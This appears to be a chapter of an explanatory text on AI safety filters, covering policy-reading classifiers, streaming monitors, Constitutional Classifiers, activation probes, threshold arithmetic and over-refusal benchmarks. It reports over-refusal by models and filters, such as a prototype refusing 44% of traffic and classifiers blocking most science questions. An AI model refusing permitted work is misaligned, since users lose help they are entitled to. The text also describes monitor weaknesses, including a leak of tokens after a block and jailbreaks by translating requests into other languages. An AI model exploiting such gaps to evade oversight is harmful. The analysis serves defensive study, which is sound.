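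A trained classifier has its policy built into its weights, so changing the policy means labelling new examples and training again. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that instead take the policy as input along with the text to be classified. The models have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Each model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict, and the developer decides how to act on the verdict.

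OpenAI's example is a video game forum that wants to identify posts about cheating. Suppose its policy covers every post that mentions a cheat, and players complain that they can no longer report bugs. With a trained classifier, the forum would have to find and relabel the affected examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it can add a sentence exempting bug reports, and the new rule applies from the next post. "The item-copying glitch still works, please fix it" should now pass. A detailed guide to the same glitch might also pass if its author puts "Bug report" at the top, unless the policy explains what a genuine report looks like. The results therefore depend heavily on the policy's wording. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives advice on how to write a policy and how long it should be.

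OpenAI developed the method for its own use in a tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding a model for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often begins with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns which risks occur in practice. Adjusting a policy is faster than retraining a classifier.

This flexibility does not necessarily improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9 for both models on the company's moderation set. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages that users sent to a chatbot, the larger model scores 79.3 and the smaller 79.9. Kavumba and colleagues list scores of 81.2 and 81.7 on these two tests for Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B, a much smaller model, in loose mode. The comparison is rough, and the moderation set may favour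 OpenAI's models, because OpenAI labelled it and gave the models its own policies. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

The advantage should be greater when a rule is new or unusual. OpenAI tested this by giving the models several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it is based on and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The test is severe, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

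The reasoning takes time and computing power because the model must generate it token by token before giving a verdict. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. To reduce this, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm, and sends only the text they select to Safety Reasoner. It sets these classifiers for high recall because Safety Reasoner can correct false positives but never receives the texts the classifiers miss. If a classifier selects 98% of harmful texts and Safety Reasoner recognizes 95% of those, together they catch about 93%. In some products, OpenAI also lets the model reply while Safety Reasoner is still working, and intervenes afterwards if necessary.

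Unlike a bare score of 0.83, the reasoning lets a developer see why the model reached a verdict. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. So it can help a developer find an ambiguous rule, but it is not reliable evidence that the model applied the rule correctly.

### One history lesson judged by each method

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for a short paragraph on antisemitic propaganda and it writes:

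In 1879 the historian Heinrich von Treitschke published the sentence "The Jews are our misfortune". The Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* later printed it at the foot of its front page. The slogan encouraged readers to blame a small minority for whatever had gone wrong in their lives and helped prepare them to accept that minority's persecution.

A blocklist of slurs would let the paragraph through because it contains no slurs. The list would also let the slogan through on its own, so the correct result is an accident. If the provider added the slogan to the list, the filter would stop both the lesson and a neo-Nazi leaflet, but it would still miss the slogan in the original German.

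Text matching would also let the paragraph through, because the slogan is only five words long and has been out of copyright for generations. If the chatbot had copied the whole paragraph from a recent news article, the filter might block it for exceeding 200 characters, regardless of whether it was hateful.

A trained classifier's result depends on its labelled examples and the threshold. If the examples included plenty of history lessons, the paragraph might score 0.3 for hate and the bare slogan 0.95, and any threshold between the two would separate them. If most of the examples that mentioned Jews in this way came from extremist forums, the paragraph might score 0.8, and a provider with a threshold of 0.7 would block it.

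A model that reads the policy could apply the rule OpenAI used in 2025, which allowed a hateful quotation only if the reply criticized it. The model should find the criticism in the last sentence and pass the paragraph. Without that sentence, the rule would require blocking the paragraph, even though a teacher might want to leave the criticism to the class. A school that preferred this could change the policy to accept any quotation with a named source and a date, and the shortened paragraph should then pass without retraining the model. But the new policy would also allow a propagandist's list of slogans if each had a named source and a date.

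## Checking text while it is being generated

Most of the classifiers in the previous section judge a finished reply, but chatbots usually stream their replies. If the provider holds back the text until the reply is finished and checked, a 600-token reply generated at 50 tokens a second would leave the screen blank for 12 seconds. If the provider shows the text immediately, the user may read something harmful before a filter can stop it. A filter that acts during streaming also has less context, because "If you mix the two in a closed room" could begin a safety warning or a plan to poison someone.

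### Holding back part of the reply

One compromise is to hold back a little text at a time. *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes Microsoft's description of two settings. By default, Microsoft's system collects part of the completion in a buffer, checks it and then releases it. With the asynchronous filter, the user receives each token immediately while the check runs, so a harmful sentence may already be on the screen when the filter reacts. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, suggests the asynchronous setting for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks, though this setting gives less protection.

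*SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking text one sentence at a time. The guard checks each sentence while the model generates the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. If a 600-token reply has 30 sentences, this takes 30 checks instead of one for each token, and each check ends at a complete sentence. The delay is short, but the provider still cannot take back a sentence that becomes dangerous only in combination with the next one.

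A classifier trained on complete replies works badly when applied to each fragment of a reply. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues trained such a classifier with 7 billion parameters. On complete replies, it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. When they ran it after every token, it caught 98% of the harmful replies but also stopped 37% of the harmless ones, because it treated every fragment as a finished text.

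### Scoring every token

Li and colleagues therefore built the Streaming Content Monitor, which learns from labels on individual words. Its training data, called FineHarm, consists of about 29,000 prompts with replies. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or benign, and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words. If "Wait until she leaves the house" were labelled harmful, they would mark "wait", "leaves" and "house". These labels are rough, but the researchers tried two subtler methods and got worse results.

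The monitor gives each new token a score for harm. During training, a second scorer judges the complete reply, and the training program penalizes the monitor if the two disagree. The rule is that a harmful reply must contain at least one harmful token. If *r* is the score of the whole reply and *m* is the highest score of any token in it, then:

penalty = −ln(1 − *r* + *r* × *m*)

If the whole reply scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. This teaches the monitor to connect individual tokens with the outcome of the whole reply. The second scorer is used only during training because it needs the complete reply.

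In use, the monitor stops the reply once it has counted *k* harmful tokens. When Li and colleagues raised *k* from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low *k* for children's products and a higher one for customer service. The count never resets, so a few scattered false positives could stop a long, innocent reply about crime.

The largest version caught 97.2% of the harmful replies and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless ones. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply to catch it. In a 600-token reply, that would be 108 tokens, or roughly a paragraph, which the user would already have read unless the provider held it back.

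### Forecasting the rest of the reply

The Streaming Content Monitor looks for harmful words that the model has already produced. StreamGuard, which Kavumba and colleagues introduced in April 2026, estimates how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be.

To create its training data, four language models each wrote four continuations of a partial reply, and an existing guard model scored the 16 results between 0 and 1. The average became the score that StreamGuard had to predict:

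forecast = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆) / 16

Suppose the reply so far is "If you mix the two in a closed room". If 12 of 16 possible continuations are warnings that score 0 and the other four are recipes that score 1, the forecast is their average, 0.25. If the next words are "and want nobody to notice the smell", perhaps 14 of 16 continuations would be harmful, and the forecast would rise to 0.88 before the reply contained any instructions. In use, StreamGuard estimates the forecast directly from the text, without writing continuations. This took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, less time than the chatbots in the test needed to generate a token.

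Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful replies, stopping a reply after two unsafe verdicts in a row. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, so a user could still have read most or all of that sentence. The version with 8 billion parameters stopped 92.6% of the replies on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point at which a reply has become harmful, stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. The two models wrongly stopped similar shares of the harmless replies in XSTest, 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

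Forecasting can block a reply for something the model was not going to write. Even if 14 of 16 continuations are harmful, the real reply may resemble the two harmless ones. The forecast also depends on which model wrote the continuations. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the harmful replies on time when all the continuations came from a single Llama model, but 85.9% when they came from a single Qwen model. If a chatbot is more cautious than the models that wrote the continuations, the filter could block its harmless replies because those models would have finished them harmfully.

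### Guards that judge only the question

A streaming guard can score well while making almost no use of the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026), from the company Astroware AI, reports this problem in the first version of its own guard. The company trained that version on 478,532 replies and marked the *onset* of harm, the first character of the harmful passage, in each unsafe one. Of the 144,721 unsafe replies, all but 3,122 were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training by learning which prompts tend to receive harmful replies.

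Astroware tested for this with 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed harmless. The guard correctly stopped only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs. It stopped both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never stopped only the harmless one. If its errors had come from misreading the replies, it would have stopped only the harmless one in at least a few pairs. It typically stopped the harmful reply 40 tokens before the harm began, so it would have scored well on a test that measured only speed.

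The Streaming Content Monitor cannot have been relying on the prompt alone when it stopped replies early. In FineHarm, a monitor that flagged every harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of the harmful replies, but it would also stop the 37.5% of harmless replies that answer harmful prompts. The Streaming Content Monitor wrongly stopped only 2.3% of the harmless replies.

However, it may also have learned to recognize which model wrote a reply. About 5,700 of the 14,064 harmful replies that Li and colleagues initially collected came from an uncensored model, which supplied none of the harmless ones. Astroware had trouble with a similar arrangement in an early attempt to correct its guard, when the harmful and harmless replies in each pair came from different models. Accuracy on the pairs jumped to 88%, but the average F1 on six other tests rose by only 0.16 points. Astroware attributes part of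 this gap to the guard having learned the models' writing styles.

For the final correction, a single model wrote both replies in each pair, and about half of the harmful replies began with a harmless passage. Astroware retrained a copy of the guard on 106,043 such replies and then averaged its parameters with those of the original. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912 across 12,347 replies. In an earlier round, however, the corrected copy caught 72.6% of harm that began partway through a reply, while the averaged guard caught only 47.6%. The averaged guard still had the better overall F1, because the corrected copy's scores were closer together and no single threshold separated harmful from harmless replies as well. A provider most concerned about replies that turn harmful partway through might reasonably prefer the corrected copy. *HaloGuard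 2.0* also recommends a short buffer for the most serious subjects, since even a successful stop comes after some harmful tokens.

### How false alarms add up

Checking at every token gives a filter many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it checks a harmless reply 500 times, each check has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

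1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The filter would stop about 4.9% of harmless replies, although each single check is right 99.99% of the time.

Real checks are correlated. Each one uses the same classifier on the same prompt, and the text differs from the previous check by only one token. If the classifier misreads the prompt, it is likely to be wrong repeatedly on the same reply, while other replies pass. In one of Astroware's intermediate models, the score at the first token averaged 0.59 for harmless replies that the guard would wrongly stop and 0.24 for those it would let through. If all 500 checks always agreed, the filter would stop only 0.01% of harmless replies. The true figure normally lies between 0.01% and 4.9%, and the error rate of a single check is not enough to calculate it.

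Correlation also weakens the common remedy of requiring two alarms in a row. With independent checks, this would cut the share of harmless replies stopped from 4.9% to about 0.0005%. In practice, it removes brief spikes but does little about a misread prompt, which can raise the score for many tokens in a row. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply after one score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70. The single-score rule lets it catch a harmful answer that is only one token long.

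It is safer to measure false alarms over whole conversations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this for the Iris Cyber Probe, a monitor that the company Reflection AI built to detect help with cyberattacks. They set its thresholds so that at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations triggered an alarm at any point. The monitor then flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, the longest of which ran to about a million tokens. Length still matters, because a day-long programming session with an AI agent gives the monitor far more opportunities for a false alarm than a request for a recipe.

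### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic used token-by-token checks in a system designed to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply.

The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what is allowed and forbidden. For chemical weapons, "explaining high-school chemistry" is on the permitted list and "purifying restricted chemicals" is on the forbidden one. A language model writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other software translates and rephrases these examples to add variety, and the classifiers learn from the result. Unlike the policy that gpt-oss-safeguard receives each time it classifies a text, the constitution is used only to create training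 data. Changing the rules therefore means generating new examples and training again, though nobody has to label thousands of texts by hand.

The output classifier scores the reply after every token, and the system stops the reply when the score exceeds the threshold. In training, each fragment gets the label of the complete reply, so the classifier learns to predict whether the full reply will be harmful. Training gradually shifts from using the current score to using the highest score so far, because a single high score is enough to end a reply.

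An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much to be usable. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed for each reply by 23.7%. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its rules, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers.

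The fall from 44% to 0.38 points somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of rules, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. The added refusals were also more noticeable among chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would have seen more of them than the average suggests.

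Stopping a reply also depends on the software around the classifier. During testing, a bug in that software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the text, so they still got forbidden material.

### Judging the question and answer together

The first system judged the reply without the prompt, even though a sentence such as "Use twice as much and leave it overnight" can be good advice about marinating a chicken but terrible advice about a sleeping drug. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt first and then checks the prompt and reply together as the reply is generated. The risk, as seen with HaloGuard, is that a classifier that receives the prompt may end up ignoring the reply.

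The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the older design. The researchers then reduced the compute by running a lighter check before the heavier one and by using information from inside the chatbot's own model. The table compares the four systems. In it, "serious gap" means a method that got substantial answers to more than five of a set of forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious gaps found per million test queries | Real queries refused |
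|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The security comparison rests on 13, 2, 5 and 1 gaps in the four systems respectively, so the last three may be about equally secure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing the new 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the older design, the drop is about 32%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, presumably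 including some harmful ones.

### Reading the model's activations

The final system's low-compute check is an *activation probe*. A language model calculates the next token by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. These numbers carry information about the text so far, and the model normally discards them after use. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input.

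Anthropic's probe uses the formula from the previous section, *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, except that *h* now consists of activations from every layer of the chatbot's own model. Because the model has already computed these activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. *Undercurrent* (2026) points out that the relevant signals are present while the model is still processing the prompt, so a probe can detect a problem before the model generates any harmful text.

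Harmful and harmless replies can begin with the same words, which complicates training a probe to score text during generation. "Clear the workbench and put on gloves" might open a reply about repairing a clock or one about building a bomb. If every token takes the label of the whole reply, these words are labelled harmless in one case and harmful in the other, and the probe learns to score them near 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting each token's loss in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the probe's logit for that token. A token with *z* = 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with *z* = −3. In the bomb reply, low scores on the opening add almost no penalty, provided the dangerous part later scores high. In the clock reply, a high score on any token gets a large weight and a large penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one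 odd token does not decide the outcome.

The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. When Anthropic's system escalates an exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's *z* plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

Google uses probes with Gemini, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes activation classifiers that the company added with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber misuse. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a 100-page document, one dangerous paragraph hardly changes the result. Designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or short passages did better. The study covers only prompts, so it doesn't establish how well these designs work on replies.

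A probe also works only with the model it was made for, so a provider has to train a new one for each new model. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't access the activations that a probe reads. StreamGuard and HaloGuard need only the text, so a customer can use them with almost any chatbot.

### Sending doubtful cases to a second check

As with OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, false alarms from a cheap first check matter little if they lead only to a better check. Suppose a first stage adds 1% to the cost of generating a reply and sends 5% of the traffic to a second stage that costs 25%. The total is:

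1% + 5% × 25% = 1% + 1.25% = 2.25%

Running the second stage on every conversation would add 25% overhead. Running it only on conversations the first stage flags reduces the overhead, and the saving depends on how often the first stage flags one. At a pharmaceutical company where the first stage flagged 40% of conversations, the total overhead would be 11%.

In the Anthropic system without a probe, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and sent it roughly 10% of the traffic. The first classifier accounted for about 77% of the computation because it ran on everything, so replacing it with a probe greatly reduced the total. Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and Anthropic puts the total added computation at roughly 1%.

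Kramár and colleagues use the probe's score differently. Their system passes requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a larger model. When the larger model handled 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Skipping the larger model saves money on obvious cases, but it also means that a harmless request is flagged whenever the probe mistakenly gives it a very high score. Anthropic's design avoids that because the second classifier contributes to every decision to refuse.

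Counting arithmetic operations understates the burden on users and providers. Alfano and colleagues measured the Iris Cyber Probe with 64 people using the model at once and each token held back until its score arrived. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token grew from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6%, but the provider needed five processors instead of four. A false alarm delays the user much longer than the scoring does. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks not directly connected with cybersecurity.

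## Wrongly blocked and wrongly passed outputs

Forbidden replies are a tiny share of what a chatbot produces, so even a filter that rarely blocks a permissible reply can block more permissible replies than forbidden ones.

### The effect of rare violations

Suppose a chatbot produces a million replies and 1 in 1,000 breaks the rules. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

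| | Forbidden replies | Permissible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,940 blocked replies, 950 (8.7%) broke the rules. If the provider cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% and still catches 95% of the forbidden replies, the filter blocks 999 permissible replies, and about 49% of its blocks are correct. The filter misses 50 forbidden replies in both cases.

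In general, if *b* is the share of replies that break the rules, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false positive rate, then:

share of blocks that are correct = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is the precision that researchers use to compare guard models, and it depends heavily on *b*. If only 1 reply in 100,000 breaks the rules, then out of a million replies, the filter with the 0.1% false positive rate catches nine or ten forbidden ones and blocks about 1,000 permissible ones, so less than 1% of its blocks are correct. The most serious categories probably have the lowest base rates, since very few people ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon.

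When a filter has low precision, a large share of the blocks an engineer sees in its log are mistakes, but the average user can still encounter them rarely. Someone who gets 20 permissible replies a day would lose one about every five days at a 1% false positive rate, and one every 50 days at 0.1%. The lower rate is achievable, at least for a narrow filter. The Anthropic system that combined a probe with a classifier refused 0.05% of real queries in total, so its false positive rate is unlikely to have been much higher than that.

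### Setting the threshold

In *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4*, Anderson sent an early version of OpenAI's moderation service a question about how to poison someone slowly without their noticing. The service scored it 0.58 for violence but did not flag it, so the threshold must have been higher. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the question, but also every harmless text that scored between 0.5 and the old threshold, perhaps including some summaries of Agatha Christie novels.

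If the scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that 58% of the texts that score 0.58 really are forbidden, there is a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Let *M* be the cost of missing a forbidden reply and *B* the cost of blocking a permissible one. Blocking a reply that has probability *p* of being forbidden is worthwhile if the expected cost of passing it is greater than the expected cost of stopping it:

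*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

If passing a harmful output is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any output it gives a probability of harm above 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, and to about one in a million if a miss is a million times as bad. At that last threshold, the filter would have to be about 99.9999% sure that a question about viruses was harmless to let it through.

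Few classifiers produce such accurate probabilities, so a provider can instead try several thresholds on labelled examples and count the errors. The table illustrates this with an imaginary classifier and a million replies, where the harm from one wrong block counts as one unit.

| Threshold | Forbidden replies missed | Permissible replies blocked | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
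|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 500 | 2,500 | 20,500 | 200,500 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 102,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 9,990 | 10,490 | 14,990 | 59,990 |

The best threshold for a filter depends on how much harm results when it passes an output it should have blocked. That harm differs between insults and weapons content, so a provider that uses the same threshold for both has almost certainly set it wrong for one of them.

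Estimates of the harm from each kind of error are mostly guesswork. A rude joke that the filter misses does little damage, particularly if the user asked for it, while instructions for growing a pathogen could kill people who never used the chatbot. But wrongly blocking an answer on a dangerous subject can also do serious harm, because a nurse who asks how much of a drug is lethal may be trying to save a patient. If a blocked user still gets a decent answer from a less capable model, *B*, the harm from a wrong block, is smaller and a lower threshold is easier to defend.

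### Whose text the filter wrongly blocks

A filter's average false positive rate can be much lower than the rate for some users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of all permissible text, but 5% of the permissible text about one minority. If that text makes up 2% of the total, the rate for everything else is about 0.92%. A provider that measured only the average would miss this difference.

Anderson says that moderation classifiers tend to over-flag speech about marginalized groups as hateful or toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw traced one cause of the problem. They studied a toxicity classifier that gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in its training data but in only 0.5% of the comments overall, so the classifier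 had learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. Adding harmless sentences that contained such words reduced the bias.

That remedy works less well if the labels are biased. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Much of this bias came from the training data's annotators, who labeled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably written in. A classifier trained on the original labels would reproduce the annotators' mistakes, and a test using similar labels would count those mistakes as correct.

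*Identity-Related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, first released in 2024 by Oghenefejiro Isaacs Anigboro and colleagues, tested five moderation services on text related to nine identity groups. The services were more likely to wrongly flag this text than other text, and their reasons for flagging it followed stereotypes. For example, they tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. Raising a single threshold would not fix this, because the errors occur in different categories for different groups.

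Output filters can also wrongly block fiction. For a 2024 audit, *Can ChatGPT Write Your Favorite TV Show?*, Yaaseen Mahomed and colleagues ran television scripts through OpenAI's moderation service. It flagged nearly 20% of the scripts that ChatGPT had written for popular shows and nearly 70% of the scripts from the shows themselves. The generated scripts were presumably tamer because the model's training had steered it away from violence and sex. A screenwriting tool that blocked every flagged text would have blocked most of the shows' own scripts.

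Outside English, filters and models can block harmless outputs as well as pass harmful ones. In *RTP-LX*, a 2024 study covering 28 languages, Adrian de Wynter and colleagues found that language models used as toxicity judges often disagreed with human judges about harm that depended on context, such as a subtly demeaning remark. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that refusals were also less reliable in languages with little training data, such as Zulu. When they translated harmful requests into these languages, GPT-4 gave harmful help in response to at least one translation for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the figure doesn't show how its current models behave.

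Evidence on newer systems is limited. In a 2025 review of nearly 300 publications, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong and colleagues found that even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention. Anthropic tests refusals in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but its overall figures combine all seven languages, so they don't show whether the model refuses harmless questions more often in one language than in another.

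Anderson describes a partial remedy called jury learning. The developer trains a classifier to predict how annotators from different groups would label a text, then chooses whose predicted opinions count in a given setting. For a discussion of transgender issues, the developer might give more weight to transgender annotators. This makes disagreement among annotators visible, but someone still has to decide whose opinions count.

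### How researchers measure unnecessary refusal

Researchers call a model's refusal of harmless requests *over-refusal*. They usually test for it with questions that sound dangerous but are not. One such test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. When Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced it in 2023, one version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts.

Rates on XSTest are now much lower. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These figures are probably too low, because the paper seems to divide by all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe ones. They match 19 and 2 refusals out of 450, and no whole number of refusals out of 250 gives either percentage. If all the refusals were of safe prompts, the true rates would be 7.6% and 0.8%. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) correctly divides by the safe prompts alone to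 calculate its false positive rate.

Partial answers complicate the scoring further. A model might answer 80 out of 100 harmless questions fully, give cautious partial answers to 15, and refuse 5. Under the scoring rules in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), 95 of these responses would count as successes on the FalseReject benchmark, where safe partial help is good enough. Under the XSTest rule, 20 would count as errors, because partial refusals are treated as refusals. The XSTest rule also combines errors on safe and unsafe prompts into one score, weighted by the number of each. A model that refused everything would have an error rate of 56%, and one that obeyed every request would have a rate of 44%, so the completely obedient model would seem better if judged by this score alone.

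Refusal rates also depend on the test questions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that several models refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench, a larger benchmark with more ambiguous requests. Alarming words alone can therefore still trigger a refusal of a plainly innocent request, and a model that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another.

Over-refusal is easier to measure than the opposite error. When two language models judged the same replies in that study, their over-refusal results had a correlation of 0.99, but their results for harmful compliance in borderline replies had a correlation of only 0.36. A refusal is usually obvious, but it is harder to tell whether a vague answer about explosives would help anyone cause harm. Published rates of wrongly passed outputs therefore deserve more suspicion than published rates of over-refusal.

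### Testing the model without its filters

Most over-refusal scores measure only the model. Other tests measure only the filter. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) counts the harmless prompts that a guard model labels unsafe. Neither kind of score measures how often the complete product refuses or blocks harmless requests.

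Current models do very well by the first measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how several models handled harmless requests on sensitive subjects and harmful ones. Anthropic tested each model without added instructions and with the instructions it uses on Claude.ai. None of the tests included the classifiers that protect the finished product.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, no instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai instructions |
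|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The trade-off between unsafe replies and needless refusals also appears without a filter. With the Claude.ai instructions, Fable 5.1's unsafe replies to harmful requests fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to about 1 in 300. Some of the replies graded unsafe were debatable. In one, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer, as many drug charities would. Anthropic graded strictly on purpose and counted such procedural detail against the model.

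OpenAI likewise tests GPT-6 Astra without its surrounding safeguards. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models, while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. Improvement on both kinds of request suggests a better model and not just a different threshold, but users may not meet fewer blocks, because OpenAI also added stronger checks around the model.

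Without its classifiers, Fable 5 refused 1 in 10,000 harmless requests in Anthropic's test. With them, it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when the testing company Vals AI tested it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

Vals AI also gave the model GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked, the combined score was 93.18%. When Vals AI counted each block as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions on an ordinary science exam. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the tasks involved the blocked subjects.

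### Biology questions and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer sure that this was enough. One reason was a test in which the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The model did better than specialized software, although nobody had trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a gene therapy or a dangerous virus.

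In the model's safety report, Anthropic judged that the model could probably speed up an expert team developing a new biological weapon. The company also acknowledged that it had put the filter's coverage and resistance to attack ahead of its precision in order to launch sooner. It later explained that the alternative was to delay the general release by weeks or months. Everyone else would have waited while Anthropic refined a filter that mainly affected biologists.

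Harmful and legitimate work are also unusually hard to separate in biology. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can describe either kind of work as medicine and be truthful enough about the individual steps.

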